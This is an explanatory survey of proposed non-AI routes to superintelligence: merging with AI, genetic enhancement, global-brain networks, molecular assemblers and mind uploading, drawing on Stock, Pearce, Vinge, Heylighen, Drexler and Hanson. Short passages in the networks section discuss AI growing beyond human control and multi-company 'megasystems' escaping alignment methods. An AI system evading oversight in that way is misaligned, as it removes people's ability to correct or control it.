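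No experiment is likely to settle whether a merged person is still the same individual. That person would presumably remember the earlier life and claim to be the same individual, but a mere successor with the same memories would make the same claim. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that no scientific test can determine whether an entity is conscious. He was discussing AI, but the same difficulty applies to someone whose mind has become mostly AI.

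Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean the extinction of our species, and The Nation (2026) objects that he doesn't expect humanity to exist in its present form for long. The second claim is accurate, but most transhumanists would not take it as a criticism. Max More rejects any sudden break, but he also expects biology to become "an increasingly vestigial component of our nature." A species can end because all its members die or because they all become something else, and only the first is plainly a disaster. These criticisms are much stronger if people are pressured into merging, or if Schneider is right that they would not survive it.

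Even someone who survives might lose control. Altman argued that the merge had already begun, citing phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. He said he found the algorithms very hard to resist himself. If that is an early merger, it has made its users more capable in some ways but less free in others. Closer links could make this worse. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from the "limited and noisy signals" that brain interfaces provide, and the more the software has to fill in, the harder it will be to tell whether a decision came from the person.

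## The case for biological enhancement

Part of the appeal of biological enhancement over implants is that a person whose brain has been improved through its genes or chemistry still does all their thinking with that brain, so no software has to guess what they intended. Its advocates differ widely in how much they expect from it. Gregory Stock claims that biotechnology, rather than implants, will change people in the coming decades. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, goes much further. He expects people to edit their own genes, become smarter, and use the extra intelligence to edit better, until they set off a biological intelligence explosion.

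Stock could be right even if machines become far more intelligent than anyone, but Pearce makes a claim about who will be superintelligent, so he has to explain why machines won't become superintelligent first.

### Stock's forecast

Stock (2002), in *The Last Human*, an excerpt from his book *Redesigning Humans*, expected enhancement to come mainly from two techniques, embryo selection and germline engineering. In embryo selection, parents choose among embryos made by in vitro fertilization (IVF) based on the embryos' genes. A few hundred couples had already done this. Germline engineering changes the genes themselves, and later generations inherit the change. Stock thought this might be a decade or two away.

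Stock expected the techniques for enhancement to arrive as by-products of ordinary medicine. Infertility doctors were learning to handle and test embryos, and the researchers behind the more than 500 gene-therapy trials of early 2001 were learning to insert genes into adult cells. Few of these doctors and researchers cared about the future of human evolution. Governments would therefore have to block molecular genetics as a whole to prevent enhancement, and Stock did not expect them to do so.

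Stock pointed to people's existing behavior as evidence that they would want enhancement. Professional cyclists took erythropoietin, a banned and dangerous hormone that can raise endurance by 10 to 15 percent. Patients with family incomes under $50,000 had two-thirds of the 400,000 cosmetic operations performed in the United States in 1994. These examples are good evidence about the risks adults will take with their own bodies, but parents may be more careful with a child. Stock thought few parents would accept even a moderate risk unless the benefit was very large.

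In a 2002 review of Stock's book *Redesigning Humans*, the philosopher Neil Levy reported that Stock expected germline changes to be easier and more powerful than changes to adults. If so, genetic engineering would do much less for people already alive, including transhumanists who hope to become posthuman themselves. Levy also questioned how much of their children's character parents could choose. Stock relied on studies of heritability, which measure how far genes account for differences between people in a particular environment. He seemed to assume that the environment stops mattering once conditions are good enough, but Levy replied that there was no evidence for this "whatsoever."

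Stock's own timetable also makes it unlikely that engineered people would reach superintelligence first. If germline engineering had begun between 2012 and 2022, the first children would turn 25 between 2037 and 2047, well after Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. Stock calculated that even a million genetically altered births a year would be less than 1 percent of births worldwide. He was answering the fear that engineering would reduce human diversity, but at that rate it would also change the species slowly.

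Stock expected people to change themselves until their descendants were no longer human in today's sense. He called this "pseudoextinction" because the lineage would continue, but he thought the prospect "seems tame compared to giving way to machines." He did not claim that biology would outpace computers. For him, the ultimate question of the era was whether the leading edge of life would move from carbon to silicon.

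### BioFuture vs. MachineFuture

Tech Central Station's *Green or Gray?* (2002), published three weeks before Stock debated Kurzweil, compared two engineering approaches, building machines and modifying organisms. People who build machines can pick stronger materials and leave out unwanted traits, but they have to know how everything works. Biotechnologists can start with an organism that already does roughly what they want and modify it. People rode horses long before they could build cars, and the first few generations of cars were not much better than horses. Vinge had used similar reasoning to argue that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI.

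The Foresight Institute's *Coverage of Foresight gathering focuses on Kurzweil Stock debate* (2002) reports that Kurzweil and Stock debated on Saturday, April 27, and that Kurzweil posted his side under the title "Arguments for a Green AND Gray Future." The Foresight Institute (2002) had billed the event as the "Debate of the Decade." According to the institute's summary, Stock expected people mostly to wear computers, not implant them.

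Reason's *What's the purpose of life?* reports that Stock told the audience he did not expect "a migration to a non-organic substrate" any time soon. He argued that joining living tissue to machinery is extremely complex, so biotechnology would be the means of lengthening lives and extending physical abilities for the next few decades. He also considered electronic devices too primitive to justify brain surgery, and said he was not going to have it to install "the moral equivalent of an electronic toaster."

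Stock's second reason is stronger than the joke suggests. A healthy person gains from an implant only what an external device can't do, and advances in computing usually improve external devices too. Kurzweil had an answer in principle, since his nanobots would need no surgery and would add to the brain's own thinking. But nobody could build them, so his answer depended on his forecast of when that would change.

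He accepted that biotechnology would come first, bringing advances such as tissue engineering and the repair of genetic defects in the first two decades of the century. He expected biology and nanotechnology to merge in the next two. Biology would then give way to nanotechnology because "there are profound limitations on biology, but nanotechnology is infinitely expandable." For example, he predicted that people would replace their cell nuclei with manufactured structures that hold the genome and make the right proteins.

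Reason's reporter remarked that a cell nucleus is already a kind of nanotechnological device, which makes the contrast between biology and nanotechnology less sharp than Kurzweil implied. Some biological limits come from the way humans happened to evolve. A baby's head, for instance, has to fit through the birth canal, and engineers might find a way around that. Other limits, such as the slowness of nerve signals, are inherent to neurons. Kurzweil has a good case for limits of the second kind, although in saying "infinitely" he claimed more than physics is likely to allow.

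Much of the debate was about happiness. Stock predicted drugs without side effects that would let people feel fulfilled all the time, and asked the audience, "Are you going to be able to resist that?" Kurzweil answered that life has purposes beyond feeling good, such as creating knowledge, a jazz riff or a good conversation. Stock asked what purpose people would have once nonbiological intelligences were more creative than they were. Kurzweil replied that biology would become trivial, and that "this whole period of transhumanism is just an interim period."

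The biological changes that people want most may have nothing to do with intelligence, which is a problem for anyone who sees biology as a route to superintelligence. Stock's happiness drugs are an example. An audience member later asked whether there was something better than becoming "chemically inspired couch potatoes" while machines continued to advance. Kurzweil thought many people would continue to expand their horizons anyway.

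Yudkowsky, who judged that Kurzweil lost, attributes to Stock an argument for a human future that does not appear in Reason's account. Stock reportedly expected pure AI to pull ahead so fast that it would leave people to their own resources. He also thought that uploading and brain-computer interfaces were too hard to be feasible, especially compared with building intelligent machines, so people would be unable to follow the machines and would be left with biology.

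Yudkowsky, one of the participants, wrote this account two days later. In Reason's version, Stock's question about creative machines refers to intelligences "of the sort you're talking about," so he may have been granting Kurzweil's forecast only for the sake of argument. In the Foresight Institute's summary, Stock expects computers to grow ever more intelligent but stay outside the body, which supports part of Yudkowsky's account. If Yudkowsky understood him correctly, Stock thought that biology would change people but that computers would be the ones to become superintelligent, so nobody on the stage was arguing that enhanced humans would get there first.

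During the questions, Yudkowsky and several others objected that an interface too hard for human engineers may not be too hard for a superintelligence. By Yudkowsky's account, Stock conceded that such machines would exist and would even be interested in helping people. This is a serious problem for Stock's position, because anyone who wanted to go beyond biology would only have to wait for the machines to solve the interface problem.

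Samantha Atkins, who had missed the debate, wrote in a reply to Yudkowsky that both speakers apparently agreed AI would advance regardless, so the remaining question was whether people would "at least get augmentation out of it." Even for augmentation, she thought medical nanotechnology would do more for people than biology.

### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Pearce does argue that biology can produce superintelligence. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, accepts that germline engineering is too slow, because its gains would build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years." He puts his hopes in the people Stock expected genetic engineering to help least, adults who change the genes in their own bodies. He calls them biohackers, and his mechanism works roughly like this:

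1. A biohacker uses "narrow" AI, meaning software that is good at one kind of task, to simulate what a genetic change would do, then adjusts the plan and simulates it again.
2. The biohacker makes the change. The first edits involve single genes and later ones involve hundreds, and stem cells might add new neurons.
3. The improved brain designs better edits and makes better use of the software.
4. The cycle repeats in the same person, without waiting for a child to grow up.

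Only a small fraction of people would need to understand the genetic code in detail, since everyone else could use the tools those experts built. Pearce also suggests that biohackers could reshape their skulls to make room for larger brains.

Pearce's own example shows how hard the second step could be. Scientists gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seemed to be more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment might try to compensate with a variant of another gene, SCN9A, that dulls pain. That change could have side effects too, and the number of combinations grows very rapidly with each added gene. Pearce expects powerful software to keep track of them.

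Testing is another obstacle. Pearce admits that proper trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades and would be hard to control because nearly everyone's genes are unique. He expects biohackers to go ahead without official trials. They would avoid ethics committees, but they would still have to wait to find out whether an edit had made them better at designing edits, while a researcher who changes a computer program can often see whether the change worked the same day.

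Biohackers could avoid most of the waiting if their simulations were accurate enough to predict the result. But the software would then do much of the intellectual work, and Pearce himself says that smarter AI gives people more opportunities to improve. The intelligence explosion he predicts therefore requires AI that can help redesign a human brain but can't take over designing better AI. His only reason to expect that combination is his doubt about digital minds.

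### Why Pearce doubts digital minds

Pearce's main argument starts from the binding problem in philosophy and neuroscience. Different parts of the brain process the color, edges and motion of a ball, yet a person sees one ball, as part of one scene. Some brain injuries disrupt this unity. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, which can be devastating. Pearce thinks that unified experience lets animals cope with a fast-changing world, and that a digital computer can't have it because it is only a collection of separate operations. He calls such machines "zombies," the philosophers' term for things that behave intelligently but have no experience, and argues that they have no self to improve.

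Pearce conjectures that brains achieve this unity through quantum coherence, a state in which many particles behave as a single system. He also uses the conjecture to answer the complaint that neurons are slow, claiming that the brain produces billions of unified quantum states per second. He acknowledges that most AI researchers would reject the idea. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that coherence across the brain would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which most people consider far too short to be useful. Pearce replies that the conjecture is testable, but without it he has no good answer to the machines' advantage in speed.

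Pearce also makes two arguments that depend less on physics. The first is that humans outdo other animals largely because they can imagine what others think and feel, which he doubts a machine without feelings could do well. The second is about the meaning of superintelligence. Bostrom defines it only by performance at intellectual tasks, while Pearce wants a "full-spectrum" superintelligence that also understands every kind of conscious experience from the inside. Someone blind from birth may know all the physics of light without knowing what it is like to see, and Pearce thinks an unconscious machine would lack this kind of knowledge about all experience.

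This may be a real gap in a machine's knowledge, but it would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Pearce lists six abilities that full-spectrum superintelligence needs and grants that faster computers clearly help with one, mathematical, linguistic and rule-following intelligence. He says this kind of intelligence is necessary for programming AI, though not enough for every purpose. Good's argument requires only that machines can design better machines, and a program does not need a self to do that.

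The argument about other minds has also weakened since 2012. Pearce wrote that language is a social skill that depends on understanding other people's intentions, but large language models now use it fluently, whether or not they experience anything. Pearce's website, HedWeb (2026), carries an update of his essay that Anthropic's AI model Claude researched and wrote after a one-sentence request.

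Although his conclusions sometimes sound more confident, Pearce says that his argument "isn't decisive" and that it is probably safest to be agnostic about whether machines will ever match these human abilities. He also suspects that the contrast between biological and artificial minds is too simple, because enhanced people would carry digital intelligence in their bodies. If he is right about consciousness, there is a strong moral reason to want superintelligent beings to be living people, because nothing would matter to a zombie, but this doesn't make the biological route any faster.

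### What Stock says now

Stock's recent work is mostly about AI. Mindplex's *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (2025), a review of his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, describes three paths he considers for the next 200 years. He dismisses one, human extinction. In another, humanity remains essentially biological, with edited genes and longer lives, and gradually takes up implants and other technology. In the third, people upload their minds, perhaps beginning with the sick and dying, and those who stay biological may eventually disappear.

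Stock now expects conscious AI, much longer lives and uploading all to arrive within those two centuries. This is a large change if Yudkowsky was right that in 2002 Stock considered uploading infeasible. He has not resolved whether an upload would be the same person, but he thinks a good enough imitation would comfort the bereaved and strongly affect society.

His view of implants has changed less. In Hunger for Wholeness' *Who Is “Generation AI”?*, a podcast interview from around the book's release, he says that people will become cyborgs "in a functional way, maybe not embedded, although that will come." He expects them to depend completely on AI for translation, memory and much of their thinking long before most of them have brain implants. This is close to the future of wearable computers that the Foresight Institute described for him in 2002. But he now expects AI to change the next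 generation most, and gives gene editing a smaller role.

Stock's recent statements about who becomes superintelligent agree with what Yudkowsky heard. Stock thinks AI is on course to become too smart for people to control, and that they won't be able to give it their values in any lasting way. In a later conversation, reported in Prisco's *A conversation with Gregory Stock (2)*, he stressed that technology will transcend pure human cognition "in virtually every way." He makes an exception for the experience of living, which he doesn't think anything will replace. Pearce would agree that this experience is important, but Stock doesn't claim that it will keep people ahead.

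He is not alarmed by any of this, because he sees people and machines as mutually dependent parts of one "superorganism". According to Mindplex, he argues that AI needs humans to build and maintain its infrastructure. Yet in Hunger for Wholeness' *Can AI Calm Our Fear of Death with Gregory Stock*, he predicts abundance because AI could replace human labor, including in manufacturing. If machines can do that work, they can presumably maintain their own infrastructure too, which would leave only the humans dependent. He also argues there that flawed humans in control of powerful technology are the greater danger, and that people will be safer when AI makes more of the decisions. That would require the machines to keep protecting human welfare after they no longer needed human help.

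## The case for networks of people and computers

Stock's superorganism is one version of the idea that the first superhuman intelligence will be a system of many people and machines, with no single mind in charge. In 1993 Vinge proposed a more practical version, based on the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide collection of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the time would have broken under their own complexity without the "group mind" that Usenet gave to the people who maintained them. No administrator understood every system, but one who posted a question could often find someone who had seen the same fault.

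Vinge expected the group mind to grow with the number and speed of connections, the size of the archives and the power of the computers. He did not explain what would turn a useful tool into something that "wakes up." Usenet shows that a group can solve problems its members cannot solve alone, but Good's intelligence explosion would also require the group to keep improving its own ability to solve them.

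The network route was politically attractive because it would include everyone. One of Vinge's reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create a "rather sinister elite." But Vinge conceded that even an Internet that wakes up along with all humankind could be a nightmare. He expected very fast links to let minds copy and merge pieces of themselves, which would leave little of the separate individual.

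### Vinge's 2010 list and Digital Gaia

In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) revised the four routes. He kept AI, intelligence amplification and "computer networks plus humanity," but replaced the separate entry for biology with "Digital Gaia," a world full of tiny networked sensors, processors and devices that act on their surroundings, some of them inside people's bodies.

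Vinge no longer treated the human and machine halves of the network as equals. The human side could never have more than a few billion members, however good the connections became, while the machine side had "a lot more headroom." People also read and think at about the same speed as they did in 1993, so as computers improve, machines do a growing share of the network's thinking even if nobody leaves. Vinge still valued this route because, like intelligence amplification, it gave hope that something like humanity could guide further progress.

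Digital Gaia needs people even less. Vinge called it a "clearcut, credible path," but his notes describe only how widespread the devices would be, not how they would come to think. He takes his examples from Karl Schroeder's novels. In one, dust motes are powerful enough to evolve an aircraft on request.

Max More also favored networks. In his 2002 letters with Kurzweil, he granted that a single runaway AI was "entirely possible," but tentatively thought the Singularity more likely to come from close human-computer interfaces or from a large network that wakes up. He suggested that this network might be a future version of the semantic Web, a plan to label online information so that computers can use its meaning. In his view, the network might be one distributed entity or a "community of minds," and interfaces and networks could work together.

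More gave little argument for this ranking in the letters, but his earlier criticism of Vinge suggests one. He had argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines before it could change much. That is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to end up inside a network, but it doesn't show that the network will become superintelligent first.

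### Metaman and the global brain

Vinge and More described something that might happen, but Stock's *Metaman*, published in the same year as Vinge's essay, claimed that the superorganism already exists. In Stock's view, people are joining to form a larger living being, which he named Metaman, just as single cells once joined to form animals. Machines belong to it as shells and teeth belong to an animal. They are not alive, but living parts made them and the whole depends on them.

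According to Stock, science, government and business serve as Metaman's brain because they combine human thought with computer calculation. He expected Metaman to have a true "mind" once its store of information was mostly electronic and as easy to rearrange as the patterns in a human brain. He attributed its speed to its ability to try out ideas in models and then build the best ones, whereas natural selection can test only physical creatures produced at random.

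Stock's interest in genetic engineering grew out of this book. Scripps College's short biography *Gregory Stock* says that after publishing it, he spent a year at Princeton studying the implications of molecular genetics, which led him to help organize the first conference on human germline engineering.

Reviewing Stock's book in *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, Hans Moravec agreed with most of it but worried that a failure in the internal workings of a single global organism could spread everywhere. He also thought Stock greatly overstated the long-term importance of the human form. Stock had written that humans and machines "are not competing; they are collaborating." Moravec replied that automation was already squeezing people out of productive work and that "old-style humans will not long remain competitive components of the global organism." Both statements can be true, since an animal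 replaces its cells even though they collaborate.

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2013) argues in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* that the Singularity will produce a distributed intelligence, the "global brain," rather than a single AI system. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* defines it as the people of the planet together with the computers, knowledge bases and links that connect them. No person, organization or machine controls it. Heylighen expected that within a few decades it would know everything needed to solve human problems and supply almost any product at negligible cost.

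Such a system needs some way to coordinate billions of members without a manager. Heylighen's answer is stigmergy, a concept that the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how insects of very limited intelligence build complicated nests. As Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, describes it, the process works like this:

1. An agent does some work, which leaves a trace in the shared environment.
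2. The trace prompts the same agent, or a different one, to do the next piece of work.
3. That work leaves a new trace, and the cycle continues until the agents have built something that none of them planned.

An online encyclopedia works in much the same way. Someone writes a poor article, one reader corrects a mistake, and another sees what is still missing, without any of them having to meet. In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen says that the environment does part of the thinking by storing information and drawing attention to what matters. In *Collective Thinking*, he adds that groups face a tension, because independence preserves different views but can fragment the group, while pressure to agree produces conformity. He thinks stigmergy is especially well suited to combining contributions without suppressing their differences.

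Stigmergy, in which agents coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings, convincingly explains how limited agents can achieve more than any of them understands, but it explains an intelligence explosion much less well. Insects have coordinated this way for tens of millions of years without using it to design more intelligent insects. A network would produce an intelligence explosion only if it improved its members or their methods and then used each improvement to make the next. Human civilization has done this with its tools, especially computers, but hardly at all with its brains. Stigmergy also works just as well for software agents, so it provides no reason to keep people in the network.

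Heylighen names several dangers on the way to a global brain, including failures that cascade through a tightly connected system and "psychological parasites," ideas that make people lose touch with reality. He also fears that a passive life will cause people to lose abilities, which would weaken the human part of the global brain as the machine part gets stronger.

### Chislenko's market of minds

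Alexander Chislenko, who worked in an MIT research group named after Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of simpler agents, wanted the network to work more like a market. In *Some thoughts on multi-agent systems and "hyper-economy"*, Chislenko (1997) writes that a price sums up what a thing is worth to everyone, so people who care only about themselves still adjust to what others need. But a particular buyer can learn little from the price about what the thing is worth to them. You can't tell from the price of a movie ticket, for example, whether you will like the movie.

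Chislenko proposed supplementing the general price with a second signal, an estimate of an object's value for a given purpose, as judged by a given agent. The system would derive these estimates from detailed records of agents' choices and their outcomes, and each agent could then compare the price with its own expected benefit. *Hyper-economy* (Chislenko and Ramakrishnan, 1998) presents methods for combining the two signals. Chislenko's first intended applications were recommendations and targeted advertising, and he hoped that the system would eventually become partly an economy, partly a community and partly a distributed AI with emerging self-awareness.

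The modest part of this forecast has held up well, since recommendation systems and targeted advertising are now widespread online. They have not turned the Web into a mind, which suggests that better signals about what people want are not enough to create one.

Unlike Stock, Chislenko argues in *Networking in the Mind Age* that the global system "will not be a gigantic superorganism." Property, privacy and security would divide it into compartments with different and sometimes conflicting views of the world. This would make learning less efficient but would keep a fault in one part from spreading. That partly answers Moravec's worry about putting all the eggs in one basket.

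He disagreed even more about the place of people. If one robot slips on a banana peel, a server can combine its experience with that of other robots and send all of them a better way to walk. People can't download skills, so Chislenko thought biological organisms could benefit from such sharing only indirectly. He expected the leading minds to be "infomorphs," beings made of information with no permanent bodies. A person who wanted to understand the infomorphs' world would have to change beyond recognition. His market could include people, but he had written in 1997 that it could also run without them.

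### A social intelligence explosion

The most recent version of the argument comes from Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three AI researchers on a team at Google. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they expect the next explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. They call the picture of one titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong."

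They argue from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization rather than better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions handle problems that no member understood. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was more intelligent than he was.

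This argument leaves out how much the brain mattered. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to keep accounts, because its brain isn't capable of it. Social organization also had little competition in the past because nobody could redesign or copy a scribe, whereas developers can redesign and copy software.

Evans and colleagues also have experimental evidence from "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They report that the steps written by models such as DeepSeek-R1 contain something like a debate, with questioning and checking between different perspectives, and that longer thinking alone does not explain the models' improvement. By strengthening this debate, the researchers showed that it helps make the models more accurate on hard problems. The debate also appeared when training rewarded the models only for correct answers.

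This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, even inside one system. But all the voices come from a single model, which one company can run on its own computers. Vinge had already guessed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would be a society of very competent parts, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't rule that out. The finding therefore fits the case for AI alone at least as well as the case for a network that includes people.

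The evidence is thinner for larger societies of agents. Evans and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of such societies. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that human engagement farmers were behind many of the AI manifestos, cult leaders and spam bots there, but that tens of thousands of agents were acting autonomously. This shows that agents can interact in large numbers, but not that doing so makes them more intelligent.

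### A separate route, or AI under another name?

The network view claims that the first superintelligence will have many members and that people will be among the members that matter. The first claim could be true of a system with no people in it. Advocates of the AI-only route already imagine thousands of copies of an AI researcher working together, which would reasonably count as a society.

One way to test the second claim is to ask what a network would lose without its people. Usenet in 1993 would have fallen silent, but the network that Evans and colleagues describe would lose much less. If it had a trillion agents, there would be about 125 for every person. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine their results without human help. A few people might still contribute something essential, which experiments on human-AI teams can measure.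 But Evans and colleagues, who insist that "humans remain in the loop," also write that most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion will be non-biological.

Vinge paraphrases the writer David Brin's suggestion that computers could add processing power to the mind while the organic part kept supplying desires and goals. Setting goals would be an important role, but it wouldn't make the system any better at improving itself. If people contributed only goals, the network would be AI with humans in charge. Vinge also hoped that machines would keep people around as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster, but people held in reserve wouldn't be doing the work.

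The network does have a stronger claim to come first. People and computers together can do research that neither could do alone, well before machines can do it unaided, and this research may produce the AI that takes over. The Internet has already done something similar. Developers trained large language models on what Evans and colleagues call the accumulated output of human social cognition, much of which people had put online. Vinge was right that the network would speed things up, but it did so mainly by supplying material for AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects the partnership to last longer. He thinks early general-purpose AI will join with people and simpler programs in a global brain, and that this whole, "rather than any individual AGI software system or robot," will reach superintelligence. This would require the AI systems to keep needing their partners as they improved.

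Even if the network turns out to be the AI route, its structure affects who can control it. Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to be docile, but a network may have no such machine to train. Schneider (2024), who argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain, warns that AI services from different companies could organize themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual alignment methods. Evans and colleagues want institutions in which AIs check each other, as when a labor department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm. They compare this to a courtroom, where the roles matter more than who fills them. The comparison works only if the agents differ enough to catch each other's mistakes, and copies of one model may share the same blind spots.

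Transhumanists who want to become superintelligent have another reason to be disappointed, because people can belong to a system more intelligent than they are without understanding what it is doing, as the scribe did.

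## The case for molecular manufacturing and for copying human minds

Transhumanists who want to become superintelligent themselves, and not just belong to a superintelligent network, have two more technologies to hope for. Uploading would give a person's mind the speed and other advantages of software. Molecular manufacturing could supply the tools for uploading and much else. In the 1990s many transhumanists expected molecular manufacturing to drive nearly every other change they wanted.

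### Drexler's assemblers

Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler's proposed assemblers would instead bring reactive molecules together at chosen points, so that a computer could control where each piece of an object went. He argued that living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, links amino acids in the order the genes specify.

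He expected development to go roughly like this:

1. Engineers learn to design proteins and use them to build simple molecular machines.
2. Those machines build tougher ones from materials such as diamond.
3. Engineers make an assembler that can build a copy of itself.
4. The copies make more copies, then build whatever people have designed.

Assemblers would have to copy themselves because a single one would be far too slow. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated that a machine placing a billion atoms per second would need about 19 million years to make an ounce of material. But if every assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, as Drexler supposed, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours.

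Transhumanists hoped that assemblers could achieve most of their goals. Assemblers might repair aging bodies cell by cell and even revive people frozen after death. They could also build computers much smaller and faster than any chip of the time. Drexler expected them to make brain-like hardware that would run about a million times as fast as neurons. The plan seemed to need a lot of engineering but no new physics, and his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) supported it with detailed calculations for molecular gears, bearings and computers. AI, by contrast, had recently disappointed many of its backers. Kurzweil later proposed using nanotechnology to connect people's brains to their machines.

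### Smalley's objections

Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a cage of 60 carbon atoms. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, he gave two reasons why assemblers could not work. A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the reaction site, so an assembler would need more "fingers" to control them than there is room for. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and some of the atoms they picked up would stick to them.

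Drexler and his colleagues replied that he had never proposed such fingers. They said an assembler would bring a reactive molecule to the right place at the right angle, and ordinary chemical forces would then complete the reaction, as they do in an enzyme. When the two men argued again in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and that living things do not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water and would resemble a factory more than a cell. Smalley still doubted that pushing two molecules together would reliably produce the intended reaction.

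Ribosomes do show that programmable construction with molecules is possible, so Smalley went too far if he meant to rule it out altogether. But they show this only for the materials that cells make. Drexler had calculations for machines that build with diamond, but no working example. Researchers in Osaka weakened the sticky-fingers objection in 2003, when they used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom from a surface and put another back, but they worked with one atom at a time, in a vacuum and at very low temperature. *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of this kind of manufacturing.

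As of 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself. The most progress has come in Drexler's first step. Biochemists now design proteins that do not exist in nature, with much help from AI, and other researchers fold DNA into planned shapes. In 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that they could direct to produce any of four versions of a compound. But they controlled it by adding chemicals to the solution, and it could not build anything like itself.

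Drexler's emphasis has moved toward AI. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he still argued for what he now called atomically precise manufacturing, with factories instead of swarms of tiny robots. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that superhuman ability could come from many AI services that each perform limited tasks, including developing better AI, a route that does not require assemblers.

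### Superintelligence without assemblers, and assemblers without superintelligence

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's ideas, Bostrom called superintelligence and molecular manufacturing the two most important future technologies. He did not know which would arrive first, but believed either would lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop assemblers quickly. If assemblers came first, people could use them to build computers more powerful than a brain. They could then try to produce intelligence with neural networks and artificial evolution, or upload outstanding human brains and run them fast. Bostrom suspected that neural networks and artificial evolution would succeed, perhaps within a few years of adequate hardware.

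However, he thought that assemblers without superintelligence would not bring a Singularity, by which he mainly meant an extremely rapid transformation, though progress would be very fast by the standards of 1998. Human engineers would still have to design all the complex machines and medical instruments that assemblers could build, and it would presumably take several years before assemblers made most things. Superintelligence without assemblers might still bring a Singularity, even if it could not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. Vinge agreed that nanotechnology alone would not be enough, because he thought tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off.

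Bostrom was right about neural networks, but ordinary chip factories supplied enough computing power for them without assemblers. AI is now helping nanotechnology instead, by speeding up protein design. If molecular manufacturing arrives, AI will probably have done much of the design work, and by then it will be too late for assemblers to start the intelligence explosion. They could still greatly affect what a superintelligence can build.

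### How to copy a mind

Uploading has a clearer claim to be a separate route, because the first superhuman minds could be people. An upload must do more than imitate someone's behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a person's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.

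The usual plan for making an emulation has five steps:

1. Preserve: technicians treat the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place. In 2018 a company called 21st Century Medicine won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for doing this with a pig's brain.
2. Scan: machines cut the brain into slices tens of nanometers thick, and electron microscopes photograph each slice. This destroys the brain.
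3. Trace: software follows every neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome.
4. Model: researchers work out how each neuron and connection responds to signals, and write this into software.
5. Run: a computer runs the model, while a robotic or simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

The fourth step is difficult because electron microscope images show little about the molecules that determine how strongly a connection acts or how readily a neuron fires. Recordings from a living brain can fill some of the gaps, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that the most complete recordings of any animal covered only about 80 percent of the brain at once. Those were of larval zebrafish, and were usually too slow to catch individual signals. They expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely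 difficult, so anyone who wants to emulate a human will have to learn to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

### Hanson's economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that uploads could arrive before AI because writing human-level software may be one of the hardest design tasks people will ever face. If so, computers could match the power of a brain long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. Uploading would avoid this problem, much as programmers can port software to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it was written in. For a brain, this means knowing how synapses and cells behave, but not how they combine to produce a thought.

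Hanson is skeptical of a runaway by a single machine, but he expected copying to transform the economy. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer:

1. She considers making a copy of herself, who would have to borrow the money for her own hardware.
2. If a lawyer's wages would repay the loan and still leave the copy with a life worth living, she agrees.
3. She and her copies continue until wages for contract lawyers have fallen to the lowest that she would accept.
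4. Most other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of the profession now consists of copies of one person.

Even if only a few uploads were willing to be copied, copies could multiply as fast as factories built the hardware and lenders financed it. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson's prediction that cheap copying would push the typical copy's income to near "subsistence" level. He still expected total wealth to rise, and argued that everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay them.

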